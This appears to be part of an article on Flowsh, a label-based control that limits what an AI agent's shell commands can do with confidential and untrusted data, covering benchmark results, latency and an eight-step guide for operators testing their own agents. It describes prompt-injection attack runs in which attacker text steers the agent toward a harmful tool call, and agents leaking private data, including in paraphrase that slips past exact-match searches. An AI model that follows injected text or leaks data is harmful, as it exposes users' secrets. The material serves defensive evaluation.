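On Terminal-Bench, 21 failures occurred because Flowsh ends all of a command's processes when the command finishes, so the agent can't leave a server running in the background. Flowsh had 26 fewer successful runs than the lax sandbox, and supporting background processes might close much of that gap.

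A real approver would make mistakes, as most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment did, so the attack results would probably be worse. Flowsh might help by asking less often. In 39 of the 45 attack runs where the agent read the attacker's text, the first approval request was for the attack itself. Kim and colleagues haven't tested whether people make better decisions with Flowsh's information.

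### How far the comparison applies

The office test has only 17 tasks, and they aren't all independent, because six of the 11 basic jobs appear in both a trusted and an untrusted version. The researchers wrote the tasks and assigned labels to suit them, so the results don't reflect the errors a company would make when labelling its own files. They also used only one model.

The three sandboxes are only a stand-in for fixed tool labels. They restrict files and network addresses, but they don't test rules such as blocking `send_mail` after `read_mail`. An agent with a narrow set of tools and well-chosen fixed labels might finish more tasks than one in the strict sandbox, but it would still have difficulty with the nine tasks that combine confidential and untrusted data.

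An operator can use a sandbox and labels together. Flowsh can also block listed files and addresses regardless of their labels, for example to keep every command away from a folder of secret keys. Kim and colleagues didn't block anything with these lists in the test, so that only the labels restricted the agent.

Flowsh also took longer to run a shell command, at 412 to 982 milliseconds compared with 61 to 78 in the lax sandbox. Most of the extra time went to monitoring inputs and reading labels. Complete tasks took 17% to 34% longer and used 17% to 55% more tokens, partly because the agent made more model calls. The delay is probably acceptable for an office task that takes about a minute, but it could add up in a job that runs thousands of short commands.

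### Testing an operator's own agent

An operator can run a smaller comparison on copies of the agent's real tools, using invented data:

1. **Plant secrets of every class.** Use unique marker strings, realistic fake records and facts written in ordinary sentences. For each secret, create an otherwise identical control run without it. *AgentSecBench* (2026) uses this method to distinguish a real leak from something the model already knew.

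2. **Write safe tasks that combine classes.** Pair each one with a similar task that would cause a leak, such as sending the same summary to Bob and then to Carol. Include some tasks that need both confidential and untrusted data.

3. **Run the same tasks with each control.** Compare no control, the fixed rules and the dynamic labels, using the same model and tools. Repeat each task several times, and test both with and without approvals.

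4. **Test with and without an attacker.** Runs without one reveal oversharing. For the worst case, have the test program replace the model's output with a harmful tool call as soon as the model receives the attacker's text. The control must then decide whether to allow that call.

5. **Record what leaves at its destination.** Ahmed and colleagues use a log of submitted data instead of the agent's own account. The operator should also check web addresses, files and messages to other agents. In tests of multi-agent systems on older models, El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026), in *AgentLeak*, found unnecessary private data in 27.2% of final answers but 68.8% of runs' internal messages. Whether an internal message counts as a leak depends on who may read it.

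6. **Search for paraphrases as well as exact text.** On 1,000 test excerpts, El Yagoubi and colleagues found only 8% of leaks by searching for exact markers. Adding patterns for known formats, such as card numbers, raised this to 18%. When they also used a language model to compare meanings, they found 93.4%, with false alarms on 4.8% of the excerpts that contained no leak. A person should check a sample of the model's decisions.

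7. **Repeat the safe tasks in long sessions.** Try the same task at the start of a session, after the agent has read five restricted items, and after twenty. This measures how much label creep reduces the agent's usefulness. Then have the agent save restricted text to a file and try to send it in a new session, which tests whether the label survives.

8. **Report the counts behind the percentages.** Give leaks, finished safe tasks and approvals separately for each combination of data. If none of n independent runs leaks, the true leak rate could still be as high as roughly 3/n, with 95% confidence. Forty runs without a leak therefore leave room for a rate of about 7%, and it takes about 300 to bring that limit down to 1%.
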